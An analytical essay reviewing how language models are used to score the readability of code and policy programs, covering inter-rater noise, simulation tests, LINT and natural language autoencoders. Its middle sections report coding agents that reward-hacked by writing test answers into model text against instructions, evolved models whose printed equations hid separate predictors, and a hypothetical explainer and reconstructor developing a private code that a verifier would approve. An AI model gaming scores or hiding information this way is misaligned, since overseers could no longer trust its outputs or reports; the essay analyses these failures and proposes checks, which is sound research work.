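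These percentages depend on the judgment of the researchers, who initially disagreed about 6% and 15% of the pairs. A more direct test would have people rate the same snippet twice, some weeks apart.

Vitale and colleagues also tried to predict individual ratings, using three labels (readable, neutral and unreadable). Even a method that always gave a snippet's most popular label would have been right only 64% of the time for the Java methods and 47% for the three-statement snippets. For the methods, GPT-4o was right 44% of the time, compared with 58% for an older model based on measured features. GPT-4o was still no more accurate than the older model when it was shown three examples of a person's ratings. Much of the disagreement between people may be noise that can't be predicted from three examples.

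### How much noise can excuse

As in the user studies of policies, disagreement between people limits the correlation that even a perfect judge could reach, but averaging more raters raises the limit. Let r be the correlation between two typical raters, and let k be the number of raters whose scores are averaged. The reliability of the average is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and the highest correlation that a judge can expect to reach is √R. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

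Buse and Weimer report that a student's ratings of the three-statement snippets correlated on average at 0.55 with the mean ratings of all the students. This implies that r is about 0.55², or 0.30. For the snippets written by ChatGPT, the alpha of 0.14 is a rough substitute for r. The table shows the resulting limits.

| Raters per piece of code | Limit if r = 0.30 | Limit if r = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
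| 1 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 120 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Noise therefore doesn't adequately explain a failure to predict average scores. The ChatGPT snippets have a median of 20 votes each, so the limit is about 0.87 even with such low agreement, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.604. Vitale and colleagues likewise conclude that self-contradictions don't significantly affect average scores.

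Noise in the human ratings is least able to explain the low agreement on the three-statement snippets. Each snippet had about 120 raters, so the limit that noise places on agreement is close to 1, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.206. Wang and Barr's regression reached 0.674 on the same snippets with weights fitted on other collections, so the ratings clearly contain a pattern that a judge could find.

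A single person is a fairer standard of comparison. On the three-statement snippets, the average student (0.55) agreed with the group much more closely than GPT-6.1 Sol did. But in Dorn's collection, individual raters also correlated with the average at around 0.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.521. On code longer than very short snippets, the model may be about as good as one more human rater. That would make it useful for screening a thousand policies, but it would not replace a group of raters.

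Averaging ratings doesn't remove biases that the raters share. Buse and Weimer showed all 120 students the same snippets in the same order, so if the students became bored or stricter towards the end, the average would reflect it. The students may also have had different tastes from professional programmers. Dorn found that operators and numbers in the code explained students' ratings, while people with industry experience gave more weight to blank space.

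GPT-6.1 Sol's results fit this explanation. Its correlations were 0.206 and 0.489 in the two collections rated by students, 0.521 in Dorn's mixed group, and 0.604 and 0.646 in the two rated by working programmers or experts. But the collections also contain different kinds of code, and the lowest correlation comes from the one with the shortest snippets. Separating the two explanations would require students and professionals to rate the same code.

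## Scores based on prediction questions, and what happens when a score is optimised

Simulation tests replace ratings with questions about a program's output, and these questions have right answers. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such tests and then had coding agents search for models that do well on them.

Their models are regression models, which predict a number from a row of a table, such as a house's price from its size and age. The same test would also work for a policy if the question were which action it takes in a given state. Bashir and colleagues print a short MicroRTS program that tries three commands on each unit. The first trains Workers until the player has five, the second sends up to two Workers to harvest, and the third builds up to eight Barracks towards the enemy.

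Suppose the player has a Base, plenty of resources and three Workers, two of which are already harvesting. What will the third Worker do? It can't train units, and the harvest command has no effect because two Workers are harvesting already, so it builds a Barracks.

Workers harvest so often that a reader could score well on prediction questions by always answering "harvest". One solution is to choose states in which the program takes many different actions. Another is to subtract the score that a reader would get by always naming the most common action.

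### A linear equation and a question GPT-4o failed

Singh and colleagues illustrate the test with a model fitted to artificial data. They generated the data from y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and included a third input, x₂, that has no effect. The fitted model prints itself as

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

The reader, GPT-4o, receives only this text and a question. If the question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01, or 5.97. Answers within a set tolerance pass.

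GPT-4o passed three of the four questions in the example and failed the inverse one, which gives a prediction of 8.50 and asks for the x₀ that produces it. Singh and colleagues say that the equation contains the information needed to solve the inverse problem but doesn't make it easy. A small decision tree would make it easy, because it shows all its possible predictions and a reader can look for the right one.

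The published numbers are inconsistent, though. The paper gives the answer as x₀ = 2.18 with the other inputs at 0, but the printed equation gives 6.51 for those inputs. With the other inputs at 0, it reaches 8.50 only when x₀ is about 2.85. If x₁ is 1 instead of 0, an x₀ of 2.18 gives 8.48, so the description probably contains an error. If the error was in the question itself, a reader that solved the equation correctly would have failed.

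Arithmetic also affects the scores. Across all the models in the study, GPT-4o passed a simple prediction question 90% of the time, but one with twelve active inputs only 24% of the time. An equation with twelve terms isn't much harder to understand than one with three, but it takes more multiplication. A person with a calculator might find both easy. The extra arithmetic would matter for the pole-balancing and racing programs, which multiply sensor readings by constants, but hardly for Karel.

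### Six types of question

The table shows the six types, with a possible version of each for policies. The versions for policies are invented.

| Type | Example from regression | Possible version for a policy | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which input matters most? | Which perception decides whether Karel turns? | 6 | 26 |
| Point simulation | What is the prediction for this input? | What does this Worker do now? | 17 | 26 |
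| Sensitivity analysis | How does the prediction change if x₀ rises by 1? | Would Karel's action change if there were a wall ahead? | 6 | 26 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Which input gives this prediction? | In what state would the program train a Ranged unit? | 2 | 26 |
| Structural understanding | Can one compute the prediction in ten operations? | Can line 12 ever run? | 2 | 26 |
| Complex function simulation | What is the prediction when the data contain thresholds or curves? | Where does Karel stop after these nested loops? | 10 | 27 |
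| Total | | | 43 | 157 |

The coding agents could use the 43 development questions during the search. Singh and colleagues held out the other 157 to check the results afterwards. They describe the split as random, but a random split would be very unlikely to leave almost exactly the same number of each type in the held-out set. Point simulation makes up 40% of the development questions and 17% of the held-out ones, so a model's score could change between the sets without any cheating.

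For some questions, the correct answer comes from the function that generated the data instead of from the fitted model. A model that fits the data badly could fail these questions even if its printed form describes it accurately. The equivalent for policies would be asking what the program should do instead of what it does.

### What the search found

In each run, a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) rewrote the Python code for a type of model, measured its prediction error on 65 datasets and its score on the development questions, then tried another idea. Nine runs produced 467 working models. Singh and colleagues ranked these and 16 standard models together by prediction error, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

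The standard models show a clear trade-off between predicting well and passing the held-out questions. TabPFN, a large neural network for tables, has a prediction rank of 0.16 (lower is better) but passes only 17% of the questions. Ordinary linear regression passes 69%, the most of any standard model, and a small decision tree passes 66%, but such models have prediction ranks between 0.60 and 0.82.

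Some of the evolved models do well on both. HingeEBM, for example, has a rank of 0.19 and passes 71%. The highest score among the ten models the paper highlights is 80%, with a rank of 0.36. With 157 questions, that score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and choosing the best of several hundred models favors those that scored high partly by luck, so the improvement over linear regression is probably real but somewhat smaller than 11 points.

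### Do other reader models agree?

Singh and colleagues had two other language models answer the questions for 41 of the regression models. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4o's, and Claude Haiku 4.5's had a correlation of 0.85. The evidence of consistency is weaker for LINT, because its published tests all used GPT-4.

Some models still scored very differently depending on the reader. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored 0.53 with GPT-4o but 0.15 with GPT-5.4, and TabPFN's score fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. The 41 models range from short equations to black boxes whose text reveals almost nothing. Any two competent readers would agree about those extremes, so a correlation of 0.83 doesn't show that these two would agree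 on which of two short equations is clearer.

More importantly, language models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. All three might find a long list of coefficients easy to read and a chart-like table hard, while people find the opposite. Singh and colleagues designed their models for AI agents to read, tested no human readers, and say it is unclear how well the score measures interpretability for people.

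The choice of reader also affected what the search produced. With GPT-5.4 as the reader during the search, the agent favored linear models and small trees over the more elaborate models of the main runs. The best of these simpler models scored about 0.73, against 0.69 for linear regression. That was a single run, but it suggests that some of the larger gains with GPT-4o depended on using it as the reader.

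### Printing the answers

The coding agents' prompt included an instruction not to write test answers into a model's text without building a real model, but some agents did it anyway. Their models scored well on the development questions and much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected the models' text and often found answers to development questions in it. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. It was most common in the Codex run with the highest reasoning setting.

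The printed answer "When x₀ is 2 and the rest are 0, the prediction is 5.97" is a correct statement about the model, and a few worked examples like it might help any reader. But the printed examples cover exactly the questions on the test, so the score no longer indicates how well a reader would answer other questions.

Singh and colleagues left out the models with suspiciously large drops and found a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores across 228 models. They take this as evidence that most of the models generalize. It is some evidence, but removing the models whose two scores differ most would raise the correlation in any dataset.

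### A simple equation over a complicated model

Held-out questions are less useful against a subtler problem, where the text shown to the judge doesn't fully describe how the model predicts. HingeEBM first fits straight-line segments to each input and then, if enough error remains, adds corrections from an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input. Its text shows only one linear equation, which simplifies the first stage and leaves out the corrections.

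In one example, the true effect of the input x₂ is 1.5x₂ when x₂ is positive and 0.3x₂ when it is negative. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190.

With x₂ at 2 and the other inputs at 0, the equation gives 2.95, close to the true value of 3. With x₂ at −2, it gives −3.19, but the true value is −0.6. According to Singh and colleagues, the hidden EBM captures this change in slope, so its prediction should be much closer to −0.6. A reader who trusted the equation would make large errors for every strongly negative x₂. The text also has the heading "Ridge Regression", which is not the method HingeEBM uses.

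Another model from the search, RidgeRFResid, prints a linear equation but adds hidden corrections from 100 decision trees to its predictions. At least four of the ten highlighted models have a separate predictor that their text leaves out.

| Model | Prediction rank (lower is better) | Held-out score | Separate hidden predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | Yes |
| DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | 0.25 | 0.71 | Unclear |
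| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 0.71 | Yes |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | Yes |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Yes |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | None described |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | None described |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 0.58 | 0.73 | None described |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | None described |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 0.73 | None described |

The four models with hidden predictors are among the five most accurate. They account for much of the apparent success in avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and readability, because their accuracy is measured on one predictor and their readability on another. The five models at the bottom of the table are a fairer indication of what the search achieved. They score slightly higher than linear regression and seem to predict somewhat better, which is a useful but much smaller improvement.

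A model with a misleading equation can pass 71% of the held-out questions because they concern models fitted to artificial data, and many of those datasets follow a simple equation, which leaves little for the hidden part to correct. The accuracy ranking mostly uses real data, where the hidden part probably matters more, but no question covers the predictions of a model fitted to any of those 65 datasets.

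A simplified summary can be useful. An analyst who wants to know roughly how income affects loan approvals may prefer one coefficient to a page of curves, provided it is labelled as an approximation. Simplifying a policy is riskier. If a controller printed a ten-line program while a neural network overrode some of the program's actions, someone could approve the program without knowing what the controller would do.

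Policy programs usually avoid this because the text is the program that runs. But a command can still contain logic that the program's text doesn't show. If a search could add its own commands to the DSL, it might find a one-line program that calls `playWell()` and put the rest of the policy inside that command.

### Why LINT should not be an objective

Bashir and colleagues warned in 2023 against using LINT as an objective function, the quantity that a search or training process tries to maximize. They compared it to BLEU, a score for machine translation that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They were concerned that the system would ignore the constraints on descriptions, and the explainer would produce text that the reconstructor can use but people can't interpret. The later preprint repeats the warning and leaves a safe version to future research.

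In 2023 they suggested using LINT to guide design decisions instead. That is safer but still a weak form of optimisation, because a designer who tries fifty versions of a search and keeps the one with the highest LINT score is maximising LINT by hand.

The risk depends on what the optimization can change. If it changes only the policy programs, the language models can't develop a code together, but the search can still find programs that score well for bad reasons. A policy whose Workers only harvest is easy to describe and rebuild, so the search might select it over a better policy with a more varied strategy. The search might also favour programs similar to what GPT-4 would write by default, which the reconstructor can guess from a poor description.

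Training the explainer and reconstructor is riskier. Suppose the explainer writes "whopping" slightly more often when a program has a nested loop. The reconstructor learns to add a nested loop when the word appears, and its programs improve. This raises the explainer's reward for using the word this way, so it does so more consistently. After enough rounds, both models reliably use "whopping" to signal a nested loop, but a person would read it as describing the size of the army. The verifier would approve the description because "whopping" isn't programming jargon.

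### A real case of training on reconstruction

No published work seems to have trained models on LINT, but Anthropic researchers have used a very similar objective for another purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation, a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text. Another copy learned to rebuild the numbers from the description. The training minimizes

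L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. As the paper notes, nothing in this formula requires z to be readable.

In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved, as Bashir and colleagues had feared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then started the training from ordinary summaries written by Claude and added a penalty for drifting from that style. The descriptions stayed readable in later runs, but the team thinks enough optimization would probably still produce a private code.

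Readable descriptions can still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) repeated the training on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, but started one version from deliberately false summaries. The false-start version's reconstructions explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 99.3% of the false-start version's claims to be implausible. In the normal version, training on reconstruction reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

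One likely explanation is that most of the score comes from a few correct details. The descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when nearly everything else was wrong. A version that started from summaries containing only the final paragraph, which covers the last word, explained 67% of the variation. A LINT description could likewise score well if it gave the right commands and numbers but completely misdescribed the strategy.

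The same experiment suggests that optimization would also remove information that human readers need. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, and training removed it within 100 steps. They think this happened because the length limit left no room for words that didn't help reconstruction. An explanation of why a policy trains Workers first helps a person understand the strategy, but it might disappear for the same reason, since the reconstructor needs only the order of the commands.

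Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the original, but not that the description is true. If the describing and reconstructing models had both memorized a numbered list of a thousand policies, "policy 417" would be a perfect description by this standard.

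### Does reverse engineering provide another case?

In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) used coding agents to clean up the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into source code. At first they rewarded the agents only for code that compiled into something structurally similar to the original. Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read because the agents kept meaningless names and low-level clutter.

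It is a good example of what happens to readability when readability isn't part of the score. The agents weren't gaming a readability score, because there was none at that stage.

Archibald and Thijssen then designed one that was meant to resist gaming:

score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × style).

The gate is 1 if the compiled code is similar enough to the original and 0.1 if it isn't. Familiarity measures how predictable the code is to a small language model. Simplicity depends on branching, nesting and length, and style is 1 minus the number of style violations per line.

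Agents guided by this score raised its average by 0.42 on a set of 210 simple C programs. But Archibald and Thijssen judged the results with the same score and had no human readers. They acknowledge that this is circular. The experiment therefore can't show whether the code became more readable or the agents exploited the score.

As long as the gate stays open, adding the kind of useless code that Bashir and colleagues used for obfuscation can raise the score. If a 20-line function has 10 style violations, adding 20 useless lines with no violations or branches raises style from 0.5 to 0.75, which adds about 0.083 to the total. The extra length subtracts only about 0.007. Repetitive lines would probably raise familiarity too. Archibald and Thijssen don't report that any agent did this.

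### What could keep a score honest?

**Hidden questions** exposed the models that recited answers. Singh and colleagues suggest going further by letting agents take the tests only through an interface that never reveals the questions. For policies, a computer could generate new states for every evaluation and find the right answers by running the program, so there would be no fixed list to memorize. But hidden questions don't catch a trick that works on every question of a certain kind, as HingeEBM shows. They also stop working as hidden questions if researchers keep using the scores on them to choose models.

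A private code should fail with a fresh reader, meaning a reconstructor that has never trained with the explainer, ideally one from another company. Having another model paraphrase each description first would also break codes that depend on particular words, like "whopping", but not codes that depend on the order of topics. Changing the reader also helps with simulation tests. HingeEBM scored 0.50 with GPT-5.4, although the paper is inconsistent about which set of questions this covers. Fresh readers are less useful against weaknesses that all language models share.

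Ordinary software, without a language model, could run HingeEBM's printed equation on real data and measure how far its results are from the actual predictions. This check would probably do more than any other single change to fix the problem with hidden predictors. A score could then count only if the text reproduces the predictions to within a stated error. Descriptions of policies are harder to check, but a computer can test specific claims. If a policy is described as never building a second Barracks, a few hundred simulated matches would give a good idea of whether that is true.

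**Periodic tests with people** are expensive, but they are the only remedy here that measures whether people understand the programs. Researchers could take one sample of programs from before the optimisation and another from after it, and ask people to predict the programs' actions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct, they would need about 90 answers for each sample, spread over as many programs as possible. If the score rises but people's accuracy doesn't, the search is improving the programs only for the reader model.

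## Whether readable to a language model is readable enough

The tests so far count a model's score as good if it agrees with people's judgments. But coding agents now read and edit programs too, and Singh and colleagues designed their regression models for agents. If a model can follow a policy and explain it to anyone who asks, perhaps the code no longer has to be readable to people.

### One policy, three purposes

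Whether readability to a language model is enough depends on why the policy needs to be readable. A person may want to check the policy without help, understand it with a language model's help, or have an agent maintain the code without any person reading it.

Take an invented delivery robot that decides before each trip whether to recharge. Its battery shows one to four bars, and the customer lives in zone 1, 2 or 3, with zone 3 the farthest away. One version of the policy is a formula:

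```
if 2*zone - 3*bars + 4 > 0: recharge
else: deliver
```

The other is a list:

```
1 bar:  recharge
2 bars: recharge for zones 2 and 3, otherwise deliver
3 bars: recharge for zone 3, otherwise deliver
4 bars: deliver
```

Both versions make the same decision in all 12 situations. A safety officer who wants to know whether the robot ever sets out with one bar can find the answer in the first line of the list. With the formula, the officer has to work out three sums.

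An agent would probably do better with the formula. If the company bought a battery with 20 bars and expanded to 15 zones, the agent could adjust three constants instead of writing 20 rules.

The list is still better than the formula if the officer has to check a model's answers. With the model's help, the officer might find both versions equally easy, because the model can answer questions about either. But suppose its answer is that the robot recharges when the battery is low and the customer is far away, which leaves out that the robot always recharges when the battery is at one bar. The officer could spot the omission by glancing at the list, but not by glancing at the formula.

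### The case for changing the standard

Models already write much of today's code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the coding assistant Copilot accounted for an average of 46% of developers' code. If agents also maintain the code, writing it for people to read may be unnecessary.

Keeping programs readable to people can reduce their performance. *Scheduling That Speaks* limits its programs to a depth of four, which keeps them small enough for people to read. Its theoretical analysis bounds how far the best program can fall short of an ideal policy, and this bound shrinks with each extra level of depth. If each level reduced the bound by 30%, going from four levels to eight would lower it from 24% of its starting value to 6%. A designer who didn't need people to read the programs could allow deeper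 ones, although good ones might be hard to find by search.

Conversation could also suit people better than any fixed text. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should work like a good teacher, keeping track of what the person knows, offering clarifications unasked, and adapting as the person learns. For the delivery robot, the model might ask the officer what happens with two bars and a customer in zone 1, then explain that case if the officer gets it wrong. A novice and an engineer could each get a suitable explanation of the same code.

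The proposal is about models that explain themselves, and Kim and colleagues admit that models often don't know why they behave as they do. A policy program avoids this difficulty because the model can read the code, and a computer can run it to check the explanation.

Kim and colleagues also concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes uses or for models that might deceive. And since every conversation is different, there is no single document that everyone can inspect and argue about. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end. A policy program could serve as the shared document instead, but only if people can read it.

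The paper offers hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. One test it proposes is whether people can predict the model's behaviour in new cases after the conversation. Researchers could run the same test on policies by comparing people who have only the code with people who can also question a language model.

### A scheduling policy and its explanation

*Scheduling That Speaks* demonstrates a simpler version of this idea, with a single explanation and no conversation. Its policies decide which job a factory should work on next. The printed program chooses among three standard rules, and starts with this condition:

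1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

If the condition holds, the factory gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. LD stands for "machine load balance", and AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. JD measures how much the remaining time varies between jobs, and ST measures how much the remaining operations vary in length.

The researchers gave ChatGPT-4.1 the program, definitions of all its terms and a description of the scheduling problem. The model correctly reported that available operations favour the rule and that a large ST counts against it. In its summary, it wrote that the policy uses the rule when there are many operations available and "resources are balanced".

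The last part is misleading, at least if "resources" means machines. Despite its name, LD measures imbalance. It is the largest machine load minus the smallest, divided by the largest, so it is zero when the loads are equal. Its weight is positive, so uneven loads make the program more likely to choose the rule.

For example, let AM, JD and ST each be 0.5 and AO be 0.1. When loads are fairly even (LD = 0.1), the left side is about −0.56 and the program doesn't choose the rule. The program does choose it when loads are very uneven (LD = 0.9), because the left side rises to about 0.07. The paper's suggested check on the signs of the weights could catch this mistake, but only if the software could match "resources" to LD.

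The weights also don't show how much each input matters in practice. ST is the difference between the longest and shortest remaining operations, divided by the longest. If operations take between 1 and 99 minutes, ST starts at about 0.99 and may stay close to that for most of the schedule. The model correctly described ST's effect as strongly negative, but an input that hardly changes doesn't explain why the program switches rules.

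The demonstration shows that a model can turn a page of symbols into a fluent, mostly correct account. No factory planner read the account and answered questions about the policy, so whether it helps anyone is untested.

### Can the reader trust the explainer?

A person who can't follow the code has to trust the model's explanation. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested whether models' summaries change when the behaviour of the code does. They made small changes to programs, had a model summarize each version, and compared the summaries by hand. In one case, they changed a function to return the last item in a data structure instead of the smallest, and GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest.

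GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of 150 changes to 50 human-written Python programs, and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. Current models may do better still. Even so, if a policy had ten details that mattered and a summary had an independent 85% chance of capturing each one, it would capture all ten only about 20% of the time.

Some summaries missed the change because they were too general to mention the altered detail, not because they said something false. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to policies. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 caught a change, it also described the code as wrong, so it may have recognized departures from familiar algorithms, and a policy found by search usually has no familiar version to compare it with.

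Khatib and colleagues considered rebuilding the code from the summary, as LINT does, but decided that errors made in rebuilding it could hide the effect of a small change. This is another reason to doubt that LINT can tell apart programs that differ only slightly.

### Do explanations help people understand code?

The most direct evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has some property. Kaufman and Murali gave 86 Python programmers short functions that worked correctly, each with an assertion written by a language model, and asked whether the assertion described the function correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong. Most of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, and they controlled whether the comment described the assertion exactly,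 left something out, added something, or did both.

Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For one function, 92% accepted the correct assertion and only 10% rejected the incorrect one. Experience with Python made no detectable difference.

Comments didn't significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Old models wrote them, but that hardly matters for the exact comments, since the researchers had checked those. The experiment collected only about 140 answers for each type of comment, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

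Incomplete comments, which left out a condition, seemed to do harm. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with an incomplete comment and 62.7% of the time with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Those given incomplete comments were also more confident than those given none (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). An explanation like "the robot recharges when the battery is low and the customer is far away" also leaves out a condition.

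People seem to like explanations from models. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites a study in which students rated them more useful than explanations by other students. But usefulness ratings have the same weakness as interpretability ratings.

A reader can understand a description without understanding the code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners read descriptions of programming problems and code that a model had written to solve them. They understood the code in only 52 of 160 tasks, and in another 55 they understood the description but not the code. Someone who reads a good explanation of a policy may likewise be able to repeat what the policy does but not to check it.

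*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 participants wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both. On average, they found 11% more errors and finished 20% faster with the code they had written alone. People who read a policy from an automated search had no part in writing it, so they can't compare it with what they meant to write.

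How well people understand a program seems to depend on how they use the model. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment with 52 developers in which those who learned a programming library with AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had the AI write the code. In a smaller study of 15 people, an AI assistant improved performance but not comprehension, though people who often verified its work understood more. These results give some support to the idea of a conversation that quizzes the reader, although none of the studies tested one.

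### Someone may have to change the policy

Even a perfect explanation doesn't make code easy to edit. Suppose the delivery robot keeps running out of power on trips to zone 2 with three bars. The officer can fix this by adding zone 2 to the third line of the list.

With the formula, changing the 4 to a 6 solves the problem but also makes the robot recharge with two bars before a trip to zone 1. No choice of constants changes only the one decision. The case with three bars and zone 2 is halfway between the case with two bars and zone 1 and the case with four bars and zone 3, and the robot should deliver in both of those. A weighted sum can't be above zero at the midpoint if it isn't above zero at either end. An agent could add an exception to the formula, but the officer would have to trust that the agent had changed nothing else.

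### The wrong reader gives errors in both directions

If people still have to read policies, a score from a language model is useful only if the model resembles those people. Bashir and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper that it may not. A model may know strategy games much better than a beginner who hopes to learn from a policy, so it could give a high score to a program that the beginner can't follow. If the policy is written in a language unfamiliar to the model, the model could also give a low score to a program that an expert would find easy.

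These errors don't cancel out, because a designer who relied on the score would keep some programs the audience can't read and throw away others it could. Newer models have more knowledge and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so overly high scores are probably the bigger problem now.

Time is also part of the mismatch. In their later preprint, Bashir and colleagues note that choosing a model also means making an assumption about how long the reader will think. A safety officer may have five minutes to look at a policy, and a quick look may give only a shallow understanding. In the assertion experiment, people spent an average of a little over two minutes on each question.

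### Would a weaker model be a better stand-in?

One remedy is to choose a model about as capable as the audience to be the reader. Telling a strong model to act like a student isn't enough, since personas barely changed the ratings in CoReEval. A smaller model is actually less capable, but to stand in for the audience it also has to fail on the same programs as people do.

Suppose beginners understand 60% of a set of policy programs. A strong model that understands all of them agrees with the beginners on 60% of the programs. A weaker model that also understands 60%, but whose failures are unrelated to the beginners' failures, agrees with them on only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a weaker model can match the beginners' average and still be worse than a strong one at predicting which programs they understand.

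The evidence on small models is not very encouraging. In the study by Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, the model whose accuracy across tasks was most like that of the students got almost every question wrong. A designer could still reward a policy search for producing programs that a small model can follow, but the search might then produce programs that suit that model's peculiarities.

Testing would be a better way to choose the reader. Researchers could give several models and a few dozen members of the intended audience the same prediction questions about the same policies, pick the model whose mistakes best matched the people's, and check the match on new policies. They could also vary how long each model may reason and how much information about the game the prompt includes, which might imitate a hurried or inexperienced reader better than using a smaller model does. Kim and colleagues likewise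 recommend models as a quick and cheap substitute for people during development, while treating people's understanding as the final goal.

### Writing for people and for models

Policies produced by a search have no comments, and it is probably better for both human and model readers to leave them that way than to add explanations that nobody has checked. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) reports a finding that wrong comments mislead models, while missing ones do little harm. The assertion experiment found something similar in people.

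People and language models also both rely on the names in a program. Khatib and colleagues changed a program so that it printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 described the program as printing wallet balances. The name "machine load balance" for a measure of imbalance may have misled ChatGPT-4.1 in the same way and could easily mislead a person, so "load imbalance" would be a clearer name for both.

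Formatting matters less to the design of a policy, because software can display the same program with different spacing for different readers.

Models and people are more likely to differ in how much length and complexity they can handle. GPT-4's summaries reflected 76.5% of changes to programs with a single function but only 17.3% of changes to programs that run several tasks at once. GPT-5.2 was not tested on the complex programs, but newer models can probably handle much more code than a person would want to read. An agent might therefore let a policy grow and still read it easily itself. Ye and colleagues compared code from five recent models with human code on 2,735 tasks and found that the models' code was about as readable overall but had more unnecessary complexity and redundant comments. They measured overall readability with a statistical model, not with human readers. Anyone who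 wants people to be able to read a policy should limit its size and hold agents to that limit.

The way conditions are written also affects how easily people can check them. When Kaufman and Murali had ten programmers think aloud, the programmers often compared an assertion with the function one condition at a time. Assertions tended to be easier to judge when they allowed this, and harder when they had the form "if this, then that". For policies, this suggests writing out each condition where it applies, so that a reader can check it separately. MicroRTS programs often leave conditions implicit, since what one line does can depend on which actions earlier lines have already assigned. Weighted sums are even harder to check piece by piece, because the decision depends on all the terms together.

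Models may also rely on different parts of the code than people do. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) compared the parts a model relied on with those that people considered relevant. The overlap (shared parts divided by all parts on either list) was 0.074 for completing code and 0.306 for writing tests. If each list had ten parts, about one would be shared in the first case and five in the second. These tasks involve writing code, so the gap may be smaller for reading it.

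When the two readers need different things, a designer can keep two versions. An agent could maintain the robot's formula while people read the list, and a computer could confirm that the two agree in all 12 situations. MicroRTS has far too many states to check each one, so the designer would have to rely on simulated matches or a mathematical proof. If neither gives enough assurance, the designer should run the version that people read.
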